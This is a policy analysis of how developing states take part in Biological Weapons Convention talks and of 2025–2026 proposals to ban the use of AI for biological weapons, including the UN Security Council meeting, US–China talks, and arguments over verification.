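UNODA's BWC Sponsorship Programme, which dates from 2011, pays for experts' economy flights and gives them a daily allowance so they can attend meetings of the convention. Priority goes to developing countries that have never taken part or cannot regularly send experts from their capitals. Sponsored experts must stay for the whole meeting and take an active part, for example by making a statement on how their country implements the convention. In 2025, countries had a single deadline, 31 March, to apply for meetings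 as late as December.

The scheme covers only official meetings. Between February and August 2026 the chair, Frederico Meyer, also held roughly monthly informal consultations, where delegates provisionally accepted a good deal of text. A diplomat already posted to Geneva could attend, but an expert who flew in for the August session would have found many paragraphs close to settled. Richer countries have trouble with timing too. When the annual meeting of the parties closed after one day in December 2025, Meyer offered the prepaid rooms for more talks. CBW Events reports that Belgium pointed out that its experts had gone home.

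### What the numbers can and cannot show

UNODA's report on that one-day meeting lists 119 delegations and 44 working papers. Twenty-six African countries, about half of those on the continent, sent delegations. Eight of the 11 members of the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN) also sent delegations, while Cambodia, Timor-Leste and Vietnam were absent.

| State or group | Delegations | Papers filed alone | Joint papers |
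|---|---|---|---|
| African states | 26 | 6 | One for all African parties; Uganda also filed one for the Non-Aligned Movement |
| ASEAN members | 8 | 5 | Malaysia filed one with China |
| India | 1 | 0 | Covered by the Non-Aligned Movement's paper |
| EU members | 25 | 5 | One for all EU members; Ireland also filed one for 50 states |
| Russia | 1 | 4 | One for 18 states, including China |
| China | 1 | 1 | One with Malaysia, and Russia's joint paper |
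| United States | 1 | 1 | None |

By these counts, African states took part about as much as European Union members, which is good news about attendance but little evidence of influence. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*, a catalogue of documents, classes at least 20 of the 44 papers as general debate statements, most of them two pages long. States filed these statements only because the debate never took place, so many of the papers would not exist in a normal year.

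Delegation size is a poor guide as well. In UNODA's *Provisional list of participants* (2025), Brazil has 17 people, France 12, China 10 and Algeria 8. India and Germany have three each, and one of Germany's is an intern. The Bahamas, Bhutan, Bulgaria and Chile have one each. Bulgaria can rely on positions the EU has worked out in advance, so having only one diplomat is less of a handicap for Bulgaria than for Bhutan. Brazil's list is long partly because it includes officers from all three armed services and officials from the agriculture, health and science ministries, who may have come to listen.

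Older data show a clearer gap between rich and poor countries. In records from 13 disarmament forums between 2010 and 2014, lower-income countries were less likely to attend, speak or hold a formal role, and they sent smaller delegations when they came (Minor, 2016, *Patterns in participation*). The pattern may have changed since, at least for formal roles in the BWC. Developing countries led or co-led four of the five groups active in August 2026: India on sanctions, Peru on confidence-building, South Africa on the cooperation fund and Pakistan on science.

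A state with a seat can propose and object, but to change a text it must also persuade the other states to accept its wording. Changing practice is harder still, because a laboratory, a DNA supplier or a ministry has to act differently. None of these counts measures changes in practice.

Niger's interventions on 18 August show that a state can set the agenda without getting its wording accepted. When Meyer asked where delegates wanted to start, Niger suggested the unfinished paragraphs on the cooperation mechanism. He agreed, and delegates, including those from every leading state, spent much of the day on the two planned bodies. But Niger could not get the United States to accept its wording on regional balance in the science body.

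### India as a go-between

India has the most ambitious strategy of these states. It presents itself as a voice for the Global South (a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and offers to find wording that both exporters and importers can accept.

On 1 and 2 December 2025, a week before the Working Group met, India held a conference in New Delhi on biosecurity for the Global South. The Tribune's *EAM highlights India's commitment to full Biological Weapons Convention implementation* reports that people from more than 80 countries attended. In *Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2025), India's foreign minister said that the Global South was the most vulnerable to biological threats and had the most to gain from stronger biosecurity, and that its voice "must therefore shape the next 50 years of the BWC". He complained that the convention had no compliance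 system, no permanent technical body and no way of tracking new science.

India has proposed a National Implementation Framework under which each party would identify high-risk agents, oversee research that could be misused, report domestically, manage incidents and train staff. India also wants verification "designed for today's world", regular reviews of science, and quick humanitarian help for any country that suffers a biological attack. Jaishankar named AI-driven design as one of the technologies that make biological manipulation easier, but proposed no rule on it. Biological risk was not among the themes of the global AI summit that India hosted two months later.

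India is an unusual representative for poorer countries. Jaishankar said that it makes 60% of the world's vaccines and has nearly 11,000 biotechnology start-ups. He described India's membership of the Australia Group as a contribution to non-proliferation, but many of the countries he was speaking for object to the group's controls. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has a better claim to speak for developing countries as a whole, submitted its paper to the December meeting through Uganda.

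This mixed position is useful in negotiations. Besides co-leading the talks on sanctions, India tried in August to resolve a dispute over donors to the cooperation fund. France and Sweden disagreed about the role of donors in the Steering Group, and India suggested giving donors from outside the convention a place in the larger Advisory Group instead. Meyer then asked India to work with France and Sweden on wording. The proposal had not led to an agreed text by the end of the session, but it gave donors and recipients a third option to discuss.

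### India's rules at home

India's domestic rules cover less than India asks of others. *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (Sarawagi and Namdeo, 2026) examines three sets of rules that could apply to AI and biology. Sarawagi and Namdeo are researchers at the Indian Institute of Science who wrote in a personal capacity.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Consent, security and limits on use for personal data, including health and genetic data | Design tools, automated laboratories and research that could be misused |
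| Ethical guidelines of the Indian Council of Medical Research, 2023 | AI in healthcare, with a human making important decisions | Most research outside medicine, including AI-assisted design |
| India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | AI in general, which the guidelines treat as relevant to national security | Specific duties on biological risk |

The 2025 guidelines are the easiest to build on, because they provide for an AI Safety Institute and an expert committee on technology and policy. Sarawagi and Namdeo want biosecurity specialists on that committee, national capacity to test models for biological threats, and wider adoption of international standards for screening DNA orders. The government could do all three without waiting for international talks in Geneva.

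One reason for the slow progress may be that Indian specialists disagree about the threat. In *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, Lakshmy Ramakrishnan (2024) of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think-tank, argues that media reports have exaggerated it. (She is not the Third World Network writer on the pandemic talks.) In her view, the separatist groups that pose India's main terrorist threat want public support and recognition, so they have reason to avoid a weapon that most people find abhorrent. She also warns that highly publicised claims about how easy biological weapons are to make can attract people who would use them. American intelligence found that such claims helped to interest al-Qaeda in the late 1990s.

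Her view of what AI can do predates the laboratory trials and the AI-designed phages, so it needs updating. Her point about motive doesn't depend on the technology. It still looks sound for domestic groups but is less reassuring about foreign ones. She nevertheless says India lacks a comprehensive biosecurity framework and wants it to have one. An Indian delegate who promotes national implementation in Geneva could therefore face an awkward question about implementation in India.

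### African states: laboratories first

Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, leads the union's main biosecurity work, which concentrates on laboratories. The agency's 2021–2025 plan aimed to help countries pass biosafety and biosecurity laws, train and certify staff, and keep dangerous pathogens secure. The plan predates ChatGPT, and AI was not a main focus.

African AI policy has had a matching gap. NTI's *Risky Business* (December 2024) looked at 141 countries in the Global South and found that about 38 (27%) had a national AI strategy. None of the strategies covered biosecurity, and neither did the African Union's draft AI policy. Some governments have written new policies since, so the count is now a baseline.

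The gap is less serious because a well-guarded laboratory makes it harder for anyone to carry out an AI-written plan. Jaishankar also argues that systems for detecting natural outbreaks help against deliberate ones. A health ministry with a small budget would probably do better to fund better laboratories and disease surveillance before a team to test chatbots. The gap is more serious for synthetic DNA, because laboratory security does not prevent someone from ordering it from a foreign supplier. The African researchers IBBIS interviewed blamed weak screening on unclear national rules, so Africa CDC could help by drafting a model rule on DNA purchases.

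In December 2025, the African States Parties to the BWC (2025) submitted the Nairobi Declaration, which presents their shared vision of "a universal and strengthened BWC". Its title refers to work on universal membership and full implementation. Universal membership matters in Africa because Egypt is still outside the convention.

African states are not a single bloc, despite their common declaration. Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Mali and Niger joined Russia's joint paper for the same meeting, and no African state joined Ireland's paper for 50 countries. These alignments don't determine support on every issue, since Niger found wide support for its wording on regional balance eight months later.

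Capacity varies just as much. Algeria's eight delegates included directors from its interior, justice, health and pharmaceutical ministries, while Angola sent two officials from a national arms control authority. South Africa has enough specialists to follow one subject for years. CBW Events credits it with leading the work on guidelines for states that need help after a biological attack, on which it has written several papers. A country with no frontier AI company can do this kind of sustained work, but its government has to keep people on the subject.

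### South-East Asia: guidance and voluntary codes

South-East Asian governments mostly rely on guidance. ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary and, like the African Union's draft, did not cover biosecurity when NTI examined it. The region's leaders have dealt with biology separately, issuing a declaration on biosafety and biosecurity in October 2024 that led to plans for a regional network of specialists. More than a year later, *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony, 2025) still described the network as "soon-to-be established".

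Trajano and colleagues, who work at a research school in Singapore, suggest using the network and ASEAN's health meetings to discuss AI. They want common principles for AI systems used in biological security, so that users could trace where a result came from and outsiders could audit it. They would have ASEAN emphasise transparency over verification, which differs from India's priority and suits an organisation whose members are reluctant to intrude on one another's affairs.

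Scientists and companies in the region largely regulate themselves. Singapore's biorisk association, for example, has a code of conduct for people in the life sciences. Such a code can be ready long before a treaty and may reach laboratory technicians who have no contact with diplomats. But companies can ignore it without penalty, as they can the Tianjin guidelines. Trajano and colleagues also note that national standards for research that could be misused are still new and vary widely. Singapore has licensed work with dangerous agents since the 2000s and could add AI to its existing system, while some of its neighbours would have to build one first.

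The region's countries also choose different partners. In 2024 ASEAN's members submitted a joint paper to the BWC's annual meeting, according to UNODA. In 2025 they submitted no joint paper, and five members filed their own. Thailand joined Ireland's group of 50, Myanmar joined Russia's group, and Malaysia filed its paper with China. UNODA lists the subject of Malaysia's paper as a regional workshop on implementing the convention, held in Guangzhou that November. The Philippines helped pay for other countries' experts in 2026.

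Workshops may change practice more than text negotiated in Geneva, because the people who attend them run laboratories or write regulations. The host also influences what they learn. India trains officials from Asia and Africa in export controls, and China's workshop offered South-East Asian officials help with biosafety. A small state can send officials to both, but they will hear more about the hosts' priorities than about their own country's.

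### Does wider participation improve the rules?

Supporters of giving these states a say argue that governments are more likely to see a rule as legitimate, and to comply with it, if they helped write it. They also argue that these governments know things about local conditions that outsiders miss.

The evidence that wider participation brings useful knowledge is mostly small-scale but convincing. In August delegates found that earlier BWC texts asked parties to report on cooperation "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegations checked the other five official languages, which all said every two years. Practical knowledge of disease matters too. Singapore's environment agency uses AI to predict dengue outbreaks, and people who run such a system would quickly notice if a new safeguard blocked it.

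India once attacked the Australia Group and now cites its membership with pride. This supports the claim that membership changes a government's view of whether rules are legitimate. It doesn't show that membership causes compliance, because India complied before it joined.

Minor's data similarly leave the cause unclear. Lower-income countries attended fewer meetings and were also less likely to submit the reports that treaties require. Attendance might make officials take their reports more seriously, but it is at least as likely that some ministries have too few staff to do either, in which case funding travel to Geneva would not lead to more reports.

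The first argument against wider participation is that, under the consensus rule, each additional state is one more that can block agreement. Suppose each state has an independent 1% chance of having an objection it won't drop. The chance that nobody blocks is about 67% with 40 states (0.99⁴⁰) and about 30% with 119. Crowding also causes delay. On the first afternoon of the August session, Meyer moved the unresolved text into an informal meeting, which achieved little and which one delegate called the most crowded of its kind they had known. The smaller groups he set up two days later made more progress.

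However, the calculation assumes that all states are equally likely to block, and the records of Russia, Iran and the United States contradict this. All three would take part under any plausible arrangement, so excluding Bhutan or Lesotho would save very little time. Small groups speed up drafting, but a small group can still include an African or South-East Asian state, as the one on the cooperation fund did.

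Leaving other states out doesn't guarantee speed either. The White House didn't need to persuade any foreign government when it revised its DNA screening rules, but it still finished 15 months late. AI companies have been much quicker, and it would have been a mistake to make Anthropic and OpenAI wait for a treaty meeting to approve their 2025 safeguards.

Speed and participation therefore conflict mainly over emergency measures, which states can take first and consult on afterwards. But the consultation may then change nothing because, as in the bargaining model, other states would have little left to trade once a leading state had changed practice on its own.

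These states would have more of a say if safeguards expired after two years unless a wider group renewed them. Those who wrote a safeguard would then have to take complaints seriously, including complaints from laboratories whose ordinary disease research it had blocked. But if renewal required consensus, any one member of the group could end a safeguard that everyone else wanted to keep. Renewal by a large majority would avoid this, though it would be easier to arrange for a company's policy or a screening standard than for anything adopted under the BWC, where Russia, Iran and the United States would first have to agree to give up their vetoes.

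## Proposals to ban the use of AI for biological weapons

In April 2026, senior AI scientists from China and the West asked governments to work together against the biological misuse of AI. By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the UN Security Council for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Neither request came from a state, and governments have so far responded mostly with general statements about AI.

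### From the London statement to the call for a ban

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. Their fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Tsinghua AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reproduces their statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

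The scientists asked states to recognise a "common threat" from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and to commit to preventing both. They gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination, but they did not call for a ban. In biology, they wanted developers to limit the most dangerous capabilities and datasets to vetted users, and governments to make DNA screening mandatory. They also suggested tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to the models most likely to help someone make a weapon, so that developers would not be the only ones assessing them.

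The scientists went further on cyberattacks, where they wanted thresholds for testing and delayed release written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The statement contains no equivalent proposal for biology, probably because the scientists expected serious cyber harm within a year and biological harm somewhat later.

A week earlier, more than 100 experts had met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out the organisers' principles, which call for globally inclusive governance in line with the BWC.

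The companies made their first joint appeal in June, when, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for laws to stop people using AI to create biological weapons. This seems to be the open letter on DNA screening. If so, the law they wanted would mostly bind DNA suppliers. When Amodei argued that month for mandatory tests of AI models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead.

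On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow AI progress in three steps: outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. A ban on AI-made biological weapons was a smaller request. *Silly* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a report that he hoped Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could agree on the ban at their meeting later that month. He thought a shared speed limit on AI would be much harder to agree on because of AI's military value.

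### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened the Security Council meeting, with its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, as chair. In *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, Stanciuc (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in 2023 and the United States the second in 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea, which has no permanent seat, made AI the subject of the main event of its presidency in September 2025.

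The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly among its 15 members, and the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda. An elected member can therefore get a subject discussed even if a permanent member objects, but any permanent member can veto a resolution.

Four of the speakers were outsiders. The table draws on Hürriyet Daily News (2026), dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) and The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Stanciuc (2026) reports Bengio's call for licensing in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

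| Speaker | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; common tests; better verification; reports of serious incidents |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International cooperation, with governments accountable to the public shaping the most important decisions |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; open-source models to offset concentrated power |
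| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI |
| United States | No global regulator; countries build their own expertise and share best practices |
| China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security |
| Britain | Public protection that does not depend on technology companies; AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 |
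| France | An international framework to regulate AI |

Press accounts record no reply to the proposed ban from any of the four governments. The American position doesn't rule out a ban, since a ban wouldn't have to create a regulator and Trump had called for enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention a year earlier. But the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wanted bodies like the Council to focus on building national capacity, which leaves little room for shared tests. China seems more open to rules, but its emphasis on development suggests it would resist any that limited its access to models or chips.

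### What a ban would add to the BWC

The BWC already forbids states to develop biological weapons with AI, so a new ban that only repeated this would add very little. It could bind the few states outside the convention, if they joined, and it could settle whether training a model for weapons work counts as "developing" a weapon.

The larger gap is that Article IV of the BWC obliges governments to prevent weapons work on their territory but doesn't specify what they should require of a company whose chatbot can explain virology. Amodei requested common tests and incident reports alongside the ban, so how much the ban added would depend on whether governments linked it to those measures.

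| Subject | What the BWC requires | What a new agreement could add | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons work by states | No state may do it | An explicit mention of training or adapting models for weapons | Very little without access to laboratories and computers |
| Weapons work by individuals | National laws against it | A common offence of seeking AI help for a weapon | Whether the law exists |
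| Model developers | Nothing specific | Tests before release, safeguards, and protection of model weights against theft | Published policies, and actual practice if outsiders work inside the company |
| Tests | Nothing | The same tests and threshold in every country | Scores on models that several institutes can run |
| Incidents | Consultation if a party asks for it | A deadline for reporting serious misuse or a stolen model | Reports that arrive, but not those that a state withholds |

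Incident reporting would be the simplest of these duties to start but one of the hardest to define. Anthropic's September report described scientists whose work could have served either medicine or weapons. If a draft grant application on poxviruses counted as an incident, companies would have to send foreign scientists' private work to governments on weak evidence. Companies would report almost nothing if the rule covered only confirmed weapons projects. A workable rule could start with clearer events, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery that a filter had been off for months.

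Common tests would need an agreed threshold, and even American companies do not share one. Governments could first agree on a method, including how many experts must rate a model and how long they get to work with it, and set the threshold later.

### What could be verified

Evaluators inside a company could check whether it had run the tests and turned on the safeguards. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The United States would be very unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators to Anthropic, or China to admit American evaluators to its own companies. Each government would probably have to rely on the other to inspect its own companies, unless both accepted evaluators from a third country.

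Open-weight models are easier to check than closed ones, which would favour the United States in verifying a ban. An American institute can download and test China's open models without permission, while a Chinese institute cannot inspect the internals of Claude or GPT. China could reasonably ask for some access to closed American models in return.

Counting chips would help much less in verifying a ban on AI for biological weapons than in verifying an agreement on frontier models. The genome model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them would finish in 5 million seconds, or about two months. Many universities and companies could buy or rent a cluster of that size, and adapting an existing model takes far less computation, so an inspector looking for very large data centres would miss this work.

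The post on A Plebe's Site raises the same objection, arguing that nuclear tests were detectable with 1950s technology, but a careful government can train an AI model on isolated computers. This is a strong argument against relying on a ban to stop a secret state programme. It is a much weaker argument against a duty on companies that sell models to the public, because their products can be tested.

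### The summit between Trump and Xi

Trump received Xi in Washington the day after the Council met. The two governments had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up the channel and, according to the White House, to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They also planned a regular dialogue, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's statement calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

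Biological risk seems to have received little attention in these talks. Neither leader mentions biology in the opening remarks reported in Financial Express' *US-China talks*, though Xi says that both countries must keep AI under human control and use it for good. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the American list of results, reports that Trump also argued for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. The incident channel could still carry a biological warning, for example if someone stole a model and used it to work on a pathogen.

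Unofficial talks have been more specific. In November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) brought American and Chinese experts together in Beijing. NTI reports that the experts called for closer cooperation to stop non-state actors misusing modern biology. In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, they also agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. This prohibition is clear, but it doesn't bind either government.

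The United States and China have agreed on one narrow AI rule before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment included no verification measures and required little of either side. A short joint statement on biological weapons would probably be similar.

American policy makes a deeper agreement harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants both coordination with China and tighter limits on its access to chips and chipmaking equipment. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". China may conclude that the United States wants to keep its lead and is asking China to help make that safe. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who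 prefers denying access, told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons and that their researchers should not get the most capable models. A government that accepts his view would expect China to break a ban, but might still want one so that it could cite China's promise.

### Whether two states should start

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that an agreement between them could cover most frontier models without having to satisfy nearly 190 governments. The argument is much weaker for biological design tools, because their developers are spread across more countries.

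Other countries object that they would have no say in writing the rules. The two countries could, for example, exempt their own biodefence laboratories or require scientists elsewhere to get a licence to use a model. A government in Africa or Latin America could then only accept the rules or stay out, with no chance to explain that a filter blocks its disease research. At the Security Council, Delangue listed the imbalance between a few countries and the rest of the world among the main dangers of AI. The Asilomar organisers' preference for inclusive governance also supports the objection.

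The BWC itself would probably not exist without a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and submitted a draft the next year. In August 1971 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of their own, and the convention opened for signature eight months later. The British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints of a biological attack. Under the superpowers' version, complaints went to the Security Council, where both had a veto and could block investigations of themselves.

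This history supports having two states draft the text first, if other countries can still change it. The United States and China could publish a draft before signing it and bring it to the BWC's Review Conference in 2027. The conference decides by consensus, so Russia or Iran could block the draft. The General Assembly could vote on it instead, but its resolution would not be binding. Either way, other states could comment while the United States and China still wanted their support.

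### The case that agreement is unrealistic

Lewis (2026) made the most direct case against these proposals three weeks before the Council met. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think-tank, he calls them "disconnected from reality". He argues that governments must first share a sense of danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must also agree that the danger needs a response, and keep the number of participants small.

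Lewis thinks neither China nor Russia is willing to discuss AI's risks seriously. He also suspects China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down, and says that in conventional arms talks China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. He wouldn't start talks at the UN, because of its large membership, and he wouldn't let companies take part as equals of states.

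The summit has weakened his claim about China a little since he wrote. A channel and a dialogue show some willingness to talk, but neither imposes any limits. China's non-binding AI safety framework also names biological misuse by terrorists as a danger, so the two governments agree at least partly on what the dangers are.

The argument that states need a shared fright before they will agree to a ban is less convincing for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not follow a biological crisis. Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969 partly because his officials thought the weapons had little military use, so the United States lost little by joining a treaty. A ban on AI-made biological weapons could be easy to accept for the same reason. But the Soviet Union signed the BWC and kept its weapons programme, so a state's willingness to sign is poor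 evidence that it will comply.

Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI changes neither the difficulty of using them nor the reasons not to. He says they have been used only at a salad bar and in a subway car, but this leaves out Japan's attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He is right that most states would fear infecting their own people. A small group that wants mass death would not be deterred in the same way, and such groups are the main concern of the London scientists.

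His point about verification is the hardest to answer. Early negotiators even considered restricting breweries, which use some of the same equipment as weapons plants. He also cites the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show work on chemical weapons. A warning from an AI system could mislead a government about biological weapons in the same way.

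Supporters of a ban face a trade-off between wide support and practical effect. Every state can support a short promise not to use AI for biological weapons, because nearly all have already made it under the BWC. An agreement that bound developers would do more, but the United States has rejected the kind of global rules it might require. The two leading states would probably accept no more than incident reports and a shared testing method soon, and they could adopt both without calling the result a ban.

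### The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies that any member state can follow, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates who responded to an open call. He could choose no more than two from any one country and had to consider the balance of regions and of men and women.

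The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegation called the panel an overreach by the UN, but it could not block the appointments alone, as it could have in the BWC, where one state's objection is enough to stop a decision.

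The founding resolution's list of subjects for the Global Dialogue includes safe AI systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models, but not biological risk. The resolution also limits the Dialogue and the panel to non-military matters, which would exclude a state weapons programme, though a terrorist's use of a chatbot would fit under safety. The panel can summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, so it could report on how much AI helps people develop biological weapons but could not recommend a ban.

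Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and plan to hold the next in New York in 2027. Poorer countries can speak there even if they have no frontier AI company or Security Council seat, but the Dialogue cannot impose obligations on anyone. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, whose International AI Safety Report already covers biology, may be the person best placed to put the subject on the panel's agenda. He also helped found the London dialogues and briefed the Security Council. A few well-connected scientists like him can therefore raise the same issue in forums that governments keep separate.

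### Company executives as agenda-setters

Amodei, a company executive, proposed the ban to the Security Council. The Council's rules allow it to invite anyone it thinks can supply useful information, but guests cannot submit a resolution or vote. France's decision to convene the meeting therefore mattered as much as what Amodei said. Press accounts present his ban as one example of a narrow agreement, with no definitions or duties. A state would have to turn the proposal into a draft text.

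Executives have information that governments need, such as what unreleased models can do and which safeguards fail, but their companies also have a stake in the rules. Anthropic already tests its models and blocks dangerous requests, so a rule based on its own practice would be easier for it to follow than for a competitor that releases open weights. All three company speakers came from firms based in the United States, but they disagreed in public. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, defended them as a check on concentrated power.

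Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Bengio telling governments not to accept "the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", because the companies had chosen to run it. Altman told the same meeting that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decide what their models may explain about biology.

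The choice of forum gives leading states a further advantage. The Stimson Center, an American think-tank, noted in writing about the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. When an American executive presents a proposal there, two unusually influential groups, AI companies and the permanent members, hear each other's views first. Lewis proposes keeping companies out of the negotiations, but negotiators would then know less about the models they were regulating. States could instead do the drafting themselves but publicly question company experts, independent testers and scientists from countries that only use the models.
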